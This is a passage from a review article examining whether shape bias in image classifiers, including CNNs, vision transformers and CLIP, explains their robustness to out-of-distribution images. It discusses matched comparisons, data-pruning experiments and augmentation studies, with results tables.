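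|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet, CNNs | 14 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 49 → 50 |
| ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet, transformers | 16 | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 49 → 58 |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 49 → 47 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then training of the last layer only | 13 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 47 → 44 |
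| Self-supervised pretraining, then fine-tuning of the whole network | 25 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 47 → 61 |
| Semi-supervised training (labelled and unlabelled images) | 13 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 47 → 48 |
| Vision-language training | 24 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 45 → 74 |

The table omits an eighth comparison, of networks trained under the newer recipes, because their corruption scores conflict with Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements. The semi-supervised row may also be less reliable because it includes the ResNet-50 trained on about a billion images, whose scores looked doubtful.

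Shape bias rises in every row, and OOD robustness never falls. But the rows with larger increases in shape bias don't tend to have larger increases in OOD robustness (the rank correlation across the seven rows is -0.02). Seven rounded averages can't rule out a relation, but the individual rows are informative.

Adversarial training produced the largest increase in shape bias, 0.43, but raised OOD robustness by 0.03, which is not statistically significant. Vision-language training raised shape bias by 0.21 and OOD robustness by 0.44, a gain about 30 times larger per unit of shape bias. Lost clean accuracy can't explain the difference, because the two kinds of training reduced it by similar amounts, 8 points and 7 points. Adversarial training may also destroy useful information about fine detail, which would cancel the benefit of shape bias. If so, one still could not infer a network's robustness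 from its shape bias without knowing how the network acquired it.

Fully fine-tuned self-supervised models are the clearest case in the other direction. Their OOD robustness rose significantly, by 0.15, while their shape bias rose by only 0.01. Hesse and colleagues attribute these models' general improvement partly to the larger datasets that self-supervised learning can use. The comparison therefore changes the data as well as the method, but it shows that a large gain on images without ordinary texture can occur with almost no change in the cue-conflict score.

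In the two ImageNet-21k rows, the change of dataset raised shape bias by about the same small amount in CNNs and transformers, but only the transformers improved on the OOD tests. Their gain of 0.08 is significant only at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1.

Averages can hide a relation within the pairs, so it helps to look at single networks. Hesse and colleagues list four vision transformers of almost the same size, between 86 and 90 million parameters:

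| Network | Training | Shape bias | OOD robustness | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | supervised, ImageNet | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16-MAE | self-supervised on ImageNet by filling in hidden parts of images, then fine-tuned | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2-B | self-supervised on 142 million images, then training of the last layer only | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| EVA02-B/14 | self-supervised, ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

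EVA02-B/14 has the lowest shape bias of the four and the highest OOD robustness. DINOv2-B gained on both measures. These four networks differ in details such as patch size and are only an illustration, but they make it easy to see why the averages in the larger table diverge.

The ImageNet-C results also count against the idea that shape bias protects against damaged texture. The share of clean accuracy that models kept on corrupted images fell slightly under both adversarial training (from 0.66 to 0.62) and vision-language training (from 0.62 to 0.60), the two changes that raised shape bias most. It rose from 0.67 to 0.73 in the fully fine-tuned self-supervised models. None of these differences is significant, and the doubts about some of the corruption scores in this collection apply here too.

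### CLIP and its shape bias

Vision-language training is the only change in the table that substantially raised both measures, so it is the best remaining candidate for a case in which shape bias matters. It is also the least well matched comparison, because the training objective, the data and the method of classification all change at once. The ordinary versions learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, while the vision-language models learned from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, and most never trained on ImageNet's labels. The vision-language models classify "zero-shot", by comparing an image with a short text for each class and picking the closest match.

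Hesse and colleagues argue that the data alone can't account for the advantage of vision-language models. They ranked their models by OOD accuracy without dividing by clean accuracy, and 14 of the top 15 were vision-language models. The best scored 0.87, while the best other model trained on a large dataset, a bigger version of DINOv2, scored 0.79. They infer that the models' language component probably helps. However, DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, several times fewer than most of the vision-language models, and the content of the datasets differs too. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, discussed earlier, traced CLIP's robustness to its training data and found that language supervision contributed little.

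*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) compared shape bias in 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 ImageNet classifiers without language training. The zero-shot CLIP models had a higher shape bias than standard classifiers, classifiers pretrained on more data, and fine-tuned CLIP models. This was true even when a CNN processed the images, so the transformer architecture is not the reason.

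Model size does not explain the shape bias either. Of two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million images, the larger (ViT-L/14) had a shape bias of 0.54 and the smaller (ViT-B/32) had 0.63. Tu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training objective, which matches images to texts, but they did not train models to separate its effect from that of the data.

Fine-tuning CLIP models on ImageNet photographs weakened their shape bias until it was comparable to that of classifiers pretrained on other large datasets. Tu and colleagues warn that this may affect robustness. Their matched results on this question compare CLIP models fine-tuned at an input resolution of 224 pixels per side with otherwise matching models fine-tuned at 336 or 384. Each cell in the table gives the value for 224 pixels, then the value for the higher resolution.

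| Image encoder | Original training data | Shape bias | Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | LAION | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION | 0.43 / 0.35 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.83 / 0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION | 0.38 / 0.31 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
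| ViT-L/14 | WIT | 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.30 / 0.24 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| ViT-B/16 | WIT | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.87 |

LAION is a public collection of captioned web images, and WIT is the private collection that OpenAI used for the original CLIP. In all seven pairs, the network fine-tuned on smaller images had more shape bias and did better on stylized images, with equal or slightly lower clean accuracy. This supports the hypothesis, because the pairs match closely and clean accuracy can't account for the gain. However, larger differences in shape bias did not consistently come with larger gains. ViT-B/32 had the largest difference in shape bias (0.12) and gained one point on stylized images, while the WIT-trained ViT-L/14 had one of the smallest (0.06) and gained six. Stylized-ImageNet is also the test most like the cue-conflict images, and Tu and colleagues do not report the same comparison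 for sketches or renditions.

Tu and colleagues compared CLIP with other models on ordinary photographs using ImageNet-X, which labels how an object's appearance varies in each picture of the ImageNet validation set. They measured whether a model did better on each factor than its overall accuracy predicts. CLIP models did better than other models on six of ten factors, including colour, texture and shape, but worse on pose and on partial views, in which part of the object is hidden or cut off. Pose and partial views both change an object's visible outline, so they might be expected to hurt a network that depends on outlines. Tu and colleagues suggest a different reason, the image alterations used in CLIP's training. CLIP's high shape bias did not go with an advantage on every kind of photograph.

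### More data without more shape bias

Scale might raise shape bias even without captions. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported a shape bias of 0.87 for a network of that size trained on about four billion images. This is closer to the human score of 0.96 than almost any other model's. The result fits the association between large-scale training and shape bias but doesn't explain it, because there is no matched model, either smaller or trained on less data, to separate the effect of the network's size from that of its data.

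The counterexample is a ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and Keuper mention in passing. Its shape bias stayed at 0.21 after pretraining on YFCC-100M, a collection of web photographs, although its performance generally improved. This is only one network, but the comparison is unusually well matched, with the same architecture and many more training images. Any improvement in its robustness must have come from something other than a change in the cue-conflict score. Together with the self-supervised models, this network makes it very unlikely that, as a general rule, more data improves robustness by raising shape bias.

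### Following one model through training

A single model at different stages of its training provides a closer match than two separately trained models, since the architecture, data and objective are all the same. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder from its random starting weights to epoch 65. At each stage they took four measurements:

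- zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes;
- the share of accuracy lost when the same photographs contain Gaussian noise;
- texture bias on the cue-conflict images;
- agreement with people about how badly a distortion damages an image, using ratings from a standard database of distorted pictures.

To measure texture bias, the researchers gave the model two texts for each conflict image, one naming the shape class and one naming the texture class, and recorded which matched the image more closely. The model could not choose a third class, so the score includes images that the usual test would discard.

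During CLIP's training, texture bias, noise sensitivity and agreement with human ratings all peaked early and then declined, while accuracy rose throughout. Across the stages of training, texture bias had a correlation of 0.62 with noise sensitivity and -0.74 with accuracy. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues conclude that CLIP first learns low-level features such as texture, then relies more on shape and becomes more robust.

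The three curves fit that description, but any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one influences the other. Applying the partial correlation formula to the published values gives a correlation between texture bias and noise sensitivity of 0.48 after controlling for accuracy, and -0.33 after controlling for agreement with human ratings instead. There is therefore no sign that texture bias contributes to noise sensitivity beyond what it shares with the other low-level measure. Neighbouring stages of one model are also far from independent, and the study tested robustness only with noise on tiny photographs. It does show that shape bias and one kind of robustness can develop over the same period, but this would also happen if both resulted from better learning in general.

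CLIP's preference for shape became more like people's while its judgments of image quality agreed less with human ratings, so a model that is "human-like" in one respect may not be in another.

### Sketches and renditions in web data

A simpler explanation for CLIP's success on drawings is that its training data included drawings. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from across the web, which include cartoons, clip art, logos and pencil sketches. These test sets may therefore not involve a distribution shift for CLIP at all, in which case its high OOD accuracy would reflect the content of its training data.

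Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a narrow version of this explanation. They found that LAION-400M, a version of LAION with about 400 million images, contains near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for the ImageNet training set. CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly when its training data contained nothing similar and up to 69% when the data contained a duplicate.

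This relation is only a correlation, and common objects in common poses might be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. So the researchers tested it by changing the training data. They started with about 200 million LAION images, after removing repeats. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar still. They measured similarity by comparing the images' representations in an existing CLIP model. They then added the ImageNet training images to the remaining LAION images, so that each test image had the same nearest neighbour in both collections and was as far from the web data as from ImageNet. Finally, they trained new CLIP models from scratch.

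| Training images removed | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet validation (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Those too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the training images most similar to the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, or about a tenth, to 44.8%. The corresponding removal for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. An ImageNet-trained model with a clean accuracy of 68.3% would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, some 30 points below the pruned CLIP, so near-copies explain little of CLIP's advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues credited the rest to other properties of the data, such as scale and diversity.

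But the pruning left a gap, which they pointed out. Deleting the sketches that most resemble a test sketch of a dog still leaves sketches of cats, chairs and bicycles. From those, a model might learn how drawings relate to real objects and apply this to dogs. Excluding that possibility requires removing all drawings from the training data.

Mayilvahanan and several of the same colleagues did this a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 images from the test sets by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted an image as natural if it preserved fine-grained texture and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, setting the thresholds so that about 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there.

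By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions, or about 16 million images. In ImageNet, at least 0.4% were renditions, or roughly 5,000 images across 1,000 classes. The dataset from the earlier pruning experiment still contained at least 6.4% renditions, which explains why that experiment could not settle the question.

The sorting produced a set of 57 million natural images and a set of 16 million renditions. The researchers trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images with different mixes of natural images and renditions. They tested the models on five sets of natural images and seven sets of renditions, after removing renditions from the natural sets and natural images from the rendition sets.

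| Training data (57 million images) | Average accuracy on natural tests (%) | Average accuracy on rendition tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Training without renditions cut the model's accuracy on renditions by more than half but didn't reduce its accuracy on natural images. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions more than doubled its accuracy on renditions and lowered its accuracy on natural images by less than one point. All four training sets were the same size, so scale can't explain these differences. In further experiments with 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained only on natural images consistently reached about 0.4 of the accuracy of a model trained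 on a random sample on most rendition tests.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation across models, because the researchers changed one property of the data and kept the architecture, objective and dataset size fixed. It accounts for a large part of the vision-language row in the table of matched pairs. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are two of the five test sets used for that OOD score, and the web probably also contains images like those in the other three.

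The model trained only on natural images still recognised 17.8% of the renditions, and models that start with more natural images need fewer additional renditions to reach a given accuracy, so models do learn something from photographs that transfers to drawings. The two studies don't explain what transfers, or why CLIP does better than self-supervised models trained on large datasets, which may also contain drawings.

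Neither study measured shape bias. The researchers defined renditions by their lack of detailed texture, so adding renditions to the training data adds images on which texture is a poor guide to the class. This resembles training on Stylized-ImageNet and could plausibly raise shape bias, which might in turn make the model better at recognising drawings. In that case, the training data and shape bias explanations would describe two steps of the same process. Alternatively, the model may learn what drawings of each object look like, and any rise in its cue-conflict score may be a side effect.

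Some evidence fits the idea that training data content influences shape bias. ImageNet contains very few renditions, and CLIP's shape bias falls after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 pretrained on a collection of photographs improved without gaining shape bias. But fine-tuning also changes the training objective, and the ResNet-50 was not trained on captions, so neither case isolates the effect of renditions.

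The models from *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* would allow a direct test, since they differ only in their training images and the researchers have released them. If the model trained on natural images has the same shape bias as the one trained on the mixture, shape bias can't explain the 23-point gap between them on renditions. If its shape bias is much lower, that difference could explain the gap, but the test would not show whether shape bias caused the gain or only accompanied it. Nobody appears to have published shape bias measurements for these models.

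## Experiments that change shape bias during training

Researchers comparing finished models can't control which networks have a high shape bias, but they can change shape bias by training networks of the same architecture on different images. If shape bias and OOD accuracy both rise, the cause is still unclear, because the new images change other things too. If shape bias rises a lot and OOD accuracy does not, the result is more informative, because it shows that raising shape bias is not enough to make a network robust. The new images might still have damaged the network in some other way that cancelled the benefit. This is plausible for the 2018 network trained only on stylized images, which lost 16 points of clean accuracy, but much less plausible when the networks have the same clean accuracy.

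### Edges and styles

Stylized training removes texture as a useful cue and also varies the style of the images. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects by using an edge detector to reduce the training photographs to black-and-white outlines. The outlines have no texture, so a network has to learn from shape, but they are all similar in style.

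To reduce computation, Mummadi and colleagues used 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes (25,784 training images) and a ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50. The baseline network trained on ordinary photographs. The other networks trained for 75 passes on altered images and then for 75 more on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. In this second stage, plain and stylized edge images had a hundredth of the weight of photographs, because a larger weight lowered clean accuracy. All the networks ended with a clean accuracy of about 87%, so differences in clean accuracy can hardly explain differences in their robustness.

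The "blend" in the table is a half-and-half average of a photograph and a stylized version of its outlines. Only 100 of the cue-conflict images have both their shape class and their texture class among the 20 classes. The shape bias column shows the usual ratio, calculated from the published counts for these images. The last column shows average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
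|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7 |
| Edges | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edges | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8 |
| Edges, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6 |
| Blend of stylized edges and photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0 |

Training on edges more than tripled shape bias, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by 2.7 points. Of the five altered networks, the one trained on the blend had the lowest shape bias and the highest accuracy on corrupted images, 17 points above the edge network. The four networks trained on stylized images all scored above 71% on corrupted images, and the two trained without stylized images scored below 65%.

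The same pattern appeared in other architectures. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images for the 20-class task.

| Network | Photographs only (%) | Edges (%) | Stylized photographs (%) | Blend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.7 | 62.0 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| ResNet-18 with a different normalization method | 57.8 | 50.8 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 80.3 | 79.0 |
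| MobileNetV2 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 70.0 |

For two of these architectures, Mummadi and colleagues also blended photographs with plain edges, leaving out only the style. DenseNet-121 scored 65.0% with plain edges and 79.0% with stylized ones, and MobileNetV2 scored 60.3% and 70.0%, respectively. They found that taking styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. They concluded that stylization works as a strong form of data augmentation, which varies the appearance of images while keeping them close to real photographs, and that the higher shape bias is only a by-product.

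Part of Mummadi and colleagues' argument depends on how shape bias is measured. They ranked networks by the number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edges (46) ahead of the one trained on stylized photographs (34). The usual measure, shape answers as a share of all shape and texture answers, puts the stylized network ahead, 0.94 to 0.75, because it almost never named the texture. That measure therefore doesn't support the claim that edge training produced more shape bias but less robustness than stylization. The comparison between edges and ordinary photographs holds on either measure, as does the result for the blend. With at most 67 shape or texture answers per network, the differences between 0.90, 0.93 and 0.94 are too small to be meaningful.

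Edge maps may also teach an unhelpful kind of shape recognition. The edge-trained ResNet-18 recognised 77.9% of the validation images when they were reduced to outlines, compared with 18.5% for the baseline. But noise and blur obscure thin, sharp lines, so learning to recognise outlines may not help with corrupted images. Raising shape bias this way did not improve corruption robustness, though some other form of reliance on shape might. Shape bias may still have contributed to the gains from stylization, since every stylized network had a higher shape bias than the baseline.

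In a further experiment, Mummadi and colleagues retrained only the scale and shift parameters of the finished baseline's normalization layers, which adjust the strength of each internal signal. Retraining them on stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 on the 400 conflict images whose shape class was among the 20. Retraining them on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%, but this doesn't test robustness to unfamiliar images because the network had trained on the same kind of damage. Mummadi and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that ordinary training already produces shape features and robust features but gives them little weight.

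### Animals, artifacts and blur

Averages over 15 corruptions can hide opposite effects. Qiu, Kan and colleagues looked for such effects among object classes and corruptions (*Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, 2024). They selected 64 animal classes and 64 artifact (man-made object) classes from ImageNet, with about 1,300 images per class, so that neither group would dominate training.

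They first trained ResNet-50s on images that kept only shape or only texture. For shape, they used edge maps and a second type of map that suppresses repeated patterns. For texture, they cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall outline but keeps the texture. They then tested each network on images of the same kind, both clean and with the 15 corruptions. The table gives accuracy for networks trained on all 128 classes.

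| Test classes | Clean, shape (%) | Clean, texture (%) | Corrupted, shape (%) | Corrupted, texture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 68 | 75 | 24 | 26 |
| Artifacts | 72 | 64 | 33 | 20 |
| All | 70 | 70 | 28 | 23 |

Shape was the better cue for artifacts and texture for animals, on both clean and corrupted images. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an artifact's function largely determines its shape, whereas differences between animal species are less visible in their outlines. On corrupted images, shape led by 13 points for artifacts, while texture led by only two points for animals. A shuffled square is also not pure texture, because it can still contain an ear or an eye.

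A network trained on the ordinary photographs showed the same division on cue-conflict images, with a shape bias of 0.21 for animals and 0.40 for artifacts. A network's overall shape bias therefore depends partly on the mix of classes in the test.

Qiu and colleagues then trained two ResNet-50s on all 128 classes, using shape-only versions of about half the training images for one and shuffled versions of about half for the other. They call the first network shape-biased and the second texture-biased because of this training, but their main article reports no cue-conflict score for either.

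They repeated the comparison with AugMix, which applies random sequences of simple alterations to training images and trains the network to classify each version the same way. One network received only colour alterations, which should encourage reliance on shape. The other received only spatial alterations, such as shifting and rotating, which should encourage reliance on texture. The table gives accuracy in percent. The noise and weather rows are averages of the published figures.

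| Corruption | Shape-only images | Shuffled images | AugMix, colour alterations | AugMix, spatial alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 30.0 | 20.1 | 52.0 | 40.4 |
| Weather and brightness (4 types) | 54.8 | 44.6 | 62.4 | 58.2 |
| Defocus blur | 42.4 | 42.7 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Glass blur | 37.2 | 39.9 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Motion blur | 45.1 | 46.1 | 50.9 | 66.9 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 64.9 |
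| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| Contrast | 41.7 | 39.2 | 68.9 | 45.1 |
| Pixelation | 55.7 | 47.2 | 65.5 | 57.4 |
| JPEG compression | 69.1 | 64.9 | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| Average of all 15, as published | 45.6 | 41.3 | 58.1 | 55.4 |

(The individual figures for the first two networks average 46.8% and 42.0%, slightly above the published averages, but the gap between the networks is about the same.)

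The shape-trained network did better on average, with its largest leads on noise and weather. The texture-trained network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which warps the image, although its lead on defocus blur was only 0.3 points. In the AugMix pair, the network expected to favour texture did better on the same five corruptions, with much larger leads on some of them.

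Qiu and colleagues argue that blurring and warping change an object's shape more than its texture, so texture becomes the more reliable cue. This fits the 2018 result that the network trained only on stylized images did worse than the standard one on defocus blur. But a simpler explanation is that networks do better on images that resemble their training data, and Qiu and colleagues also note that the blurred and warped images are closer to the texture-trained network's training data. AugMix, for example, averages several altered copies of a photograph into one image, and an average of shifted copies looks somewhat like motion blur. A network trained on edge maps may come to depend on sharp edges, which blur removes.

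If the better cue varies from image to image, a network should do best by adjusting how much it relies on shape and texture. Qiu and colleagues built a network with three output branches, trained to favour shape, texture or both, and a small component that sets each branch's weight for each image. On blurred images the texture branch got the largest average weight, 0.45, and on pixelated images the shape branch got 0.50. The network's mean corruption error (lower is better) was 57.4, compared with 60.7 for a version with three identical branches and 79.2 for an ordinary ResNet-50. The advantage over the identical branches is modest, but it suggests that being able to switch between cues helps more than a fixed preference for either.

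### Thirty-nine augmentations

Both studies cover only a few ways of altering images. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) tested 39 augmentations by training a separate ResNet-50 with each. These included blur, noise, distortion, hidden regions, colour and brightness changes, simulated weather, and geometric changes such as rotation. Each model was trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using the original images plus an altered copy of each, and compared with a baseline trained on the originals alone. The OOD tests were the 17 sets from the 2021 survey, five grouped as style and twelve as noise.

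As shape bias rose across the networks, accuracy on the style group usually rose and accuracy on the noise group fell. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that higher shape bias does not necessarily make a network more robust, and advise developers to improve robustness directly instead of aiming for shape bias.

The evidence for these trends is weaker than the number of networks suggests. Golpayegani and colleagues show them as curves fitted to a scatter plot and give no correlation coefficients. The cue-conflict images are also one of the OOD sets, as in the 2021 survey. Here they belong to the style group, which builds in part of the positive trend. The negative trend might reflect clean accuracy, which they did not adjust for. Among Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50s, adjusting for clean accuracy made a large difference to the results for accuracy on corrupted images.

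The results for individual augmentations are stronger evidence against using shape bias as a guide. Reducing brightness improved average OOD accuracy the most, followed by a grid distortion that makes objects look narrower or wider in places. Neither is obviously related to texture. The grid distortion raised clean accuracy from 89.1% to 94.9% and average OOD accuracy from 38.9% to 43.0%. Most of the OOD gain was on the noise group (43.0% to 48.7%), with almost none on the style group (28.9% to 29.3%). Some of this improvement may come from longer training, because adding altered copies doubled the number of images in each pass. Elastic distortion, however, lowered average OOD accuracy by 3.5 points from the baseline.

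Golpayegani and colleagues also criticise the earlier experiment with edges. They argue that edge maps cannot teach a network useful shape information when, for instance, part of an object is hidden, which is a fair limit on what that experiment shows. They also object that Mummadi and colleagues tested only a few corruptions, but this overlooks the average over all 15 types in ImageNet-C.

### Renditions and real-world shifts

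The experiments with edges and shuffled images tested robustness mainly on synthetic damage. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested training methods on newly collected images, some with altered texture and some with normal texture. They created ImageNet-R for this purpose, along with three other sets:

- StreetView StoreFronts, in which a network names the type of business from a picture of its shopfront. The training pictures come from North America in 2019, and the test pictures change the year, the camera or the country (France).
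- DeepFashion Remixed, in which a network identifies clothing, and the test images change the size, viewpoint or zoom of the clothes, or how much of them is hidden.
- Real Blurry Images, 1,000 naturally blurred photographs of ImageNet objects.

The storefront and clothing sets leave texture unaltered by design, so they are a good test of whether methods that discourage reliance on texture help more generally. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50s, converted from the published error rates. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training image through another neural network with deliberately distorted internal workings.

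| Training | Ordinary photographs, 200 classes (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Storefronts, North America (%) | Storefronts, France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 36.1 | 72.8 | 43.3 |
| Speckle noise added | 91.9 | 37.9 | 71.5 | 42.6 |
| Style transfer | 91.1 | 41.5 | 70.1 | 40.7 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 73.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | 69.5 | 40.9 |

Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment each raised accuracy on renditions by 5 to 6 points, and DeepAugment and AugMix together raised it by 10.7. On French storefronts, style transfer and DeepAugment lowered accuracy by more than 2 points, while AugMix raised it by 1.3. On the clothing images, style transfer raised the score on shifted images from 55.1 to 57.1, but it also raised the score on ordinary test images from 77.6 to 80.2. Hendrycks and colleagues found that no method improved the shifted clothing score much beyond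 what the ordinary score would predict.

They count the ImageNet-R result as support for the texture bias hypothesis, since altering textures in training recovered some of the accuracy lost on renditions. Because the methods did little to improve robustness to geographic shifts, they also conclude that robustness depends on more than texture bias. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reviews the same evidence and rates texture bias as the best supported of the hypotheses it compares, but concludes that no single property of a model fully determines its robustness to natural shifts.

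Larger models and varied augmentation both helped on renditions, corrupted images and blurred photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues inferred from this that both reduce texture bias. They did not measure shape bias in these comparisons, and their inference assumes a link between texture bias and robustness, so it can't also be evidence for that link. Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements provide some of the missing evidence for augmentation. Their ResNet-50s trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, or on photographs and stylized images together, had higher shape bias and higher accuracy on renditions than the standard network. Adversarial training is a counterexample. It strongly raises shape bias, but here it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 31.4% and on ordinary photographs from 92.1% to 74.9%.

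Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised accuracy on renditions by only 1.1 points, while pretraining a larger network on about a billion Instagram images raised it from 42.5% to 75.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that artistic renditions are common on Instagram, so the larger gain, like CLIP's, may come from training on similar images.

### The developmental visual diet

In a more recent study, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), shape bias and robustness rose together by large amounts. Newborns have blurred vision, little sensitivity to contrast and weak colour perception, all of which improve over years, whereas networks normally train on sharp, full-colour images from the start. Lu and colleagues combined decades of measurements of human vision into curves running from birth to age 25 and used them to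 degrade training images, heavily at first and then less and less. They call this schedule the developmental visual diet.

The schedule changes the images in three ways. It blurs them to match the sharpness of vision at each simulated age, mixes them with a greyscale version to weaken colour, and removes weak signals to imitate low contrast sensitivity. For the contrast step, Lu and colleagues break each image into wave patterns of different frequencies and delete every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

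threshold at age t = P × β × (1 - C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, C is human contrast sensitivity at an age of t months, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings the researchers choose. When β is 0.0001, one of the values they tried, and C is close to 0, the step deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. The threshold falls as C rises, and falls further once the simulated age passes λ months.

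The main experiments used ResNet-50s trained on ecoset, which contains 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Lu and colleagues chose three versions of the diet that differ mainly in how fast the simulated child's vision matures. When it matures more slowly, the network trains on degraded images for longer.

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 | 63.0 |
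| Diet, fast development | 0.70 | 65.0 |
| Diet, medium development | 0.83 | about 58.7 |
| Diet, slow development | 0.90 | not given here |

The fast version doubled shape bias and slightly improved clean accuracy. The medium version raised shape bias in all nine architectures tested, including vision transformers. Lu and colleagues measure shape bias as the median over the 16 shape classes, which differs a little from the usual pooled ratio.

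Lu and colleagues then tested the medium version on 16 kinds of image degradation. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under pixelation, JPEG compression and similar damage. It also resisted adversarial attacks better. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the standard network. Clean accuracy cannot explain these gains, because this network was less accurate than the standard one on clean images.

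Results on IllusionBench make it less likely that the diet improved only the cue-conflict score. The benchmark contains natural scenes whose elements are arranged to form the outline of an object, such as a cat. The network with the slow diet named the hidden shape in 36.2% of these images, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylized images.

Lu and colleagues see robustness as a natural consequence of shape-based vision. Their best evidence is an experiment that applied the three changes separately and in combination. Shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.41 with blur alone, to 0.73 with the contrast step alone, and to 0.85 with all three changes. The contrast step also contributed most to robustness, and the full combination gave the largest and most general gains. One would expect this pattern if shape bias improves robustness.

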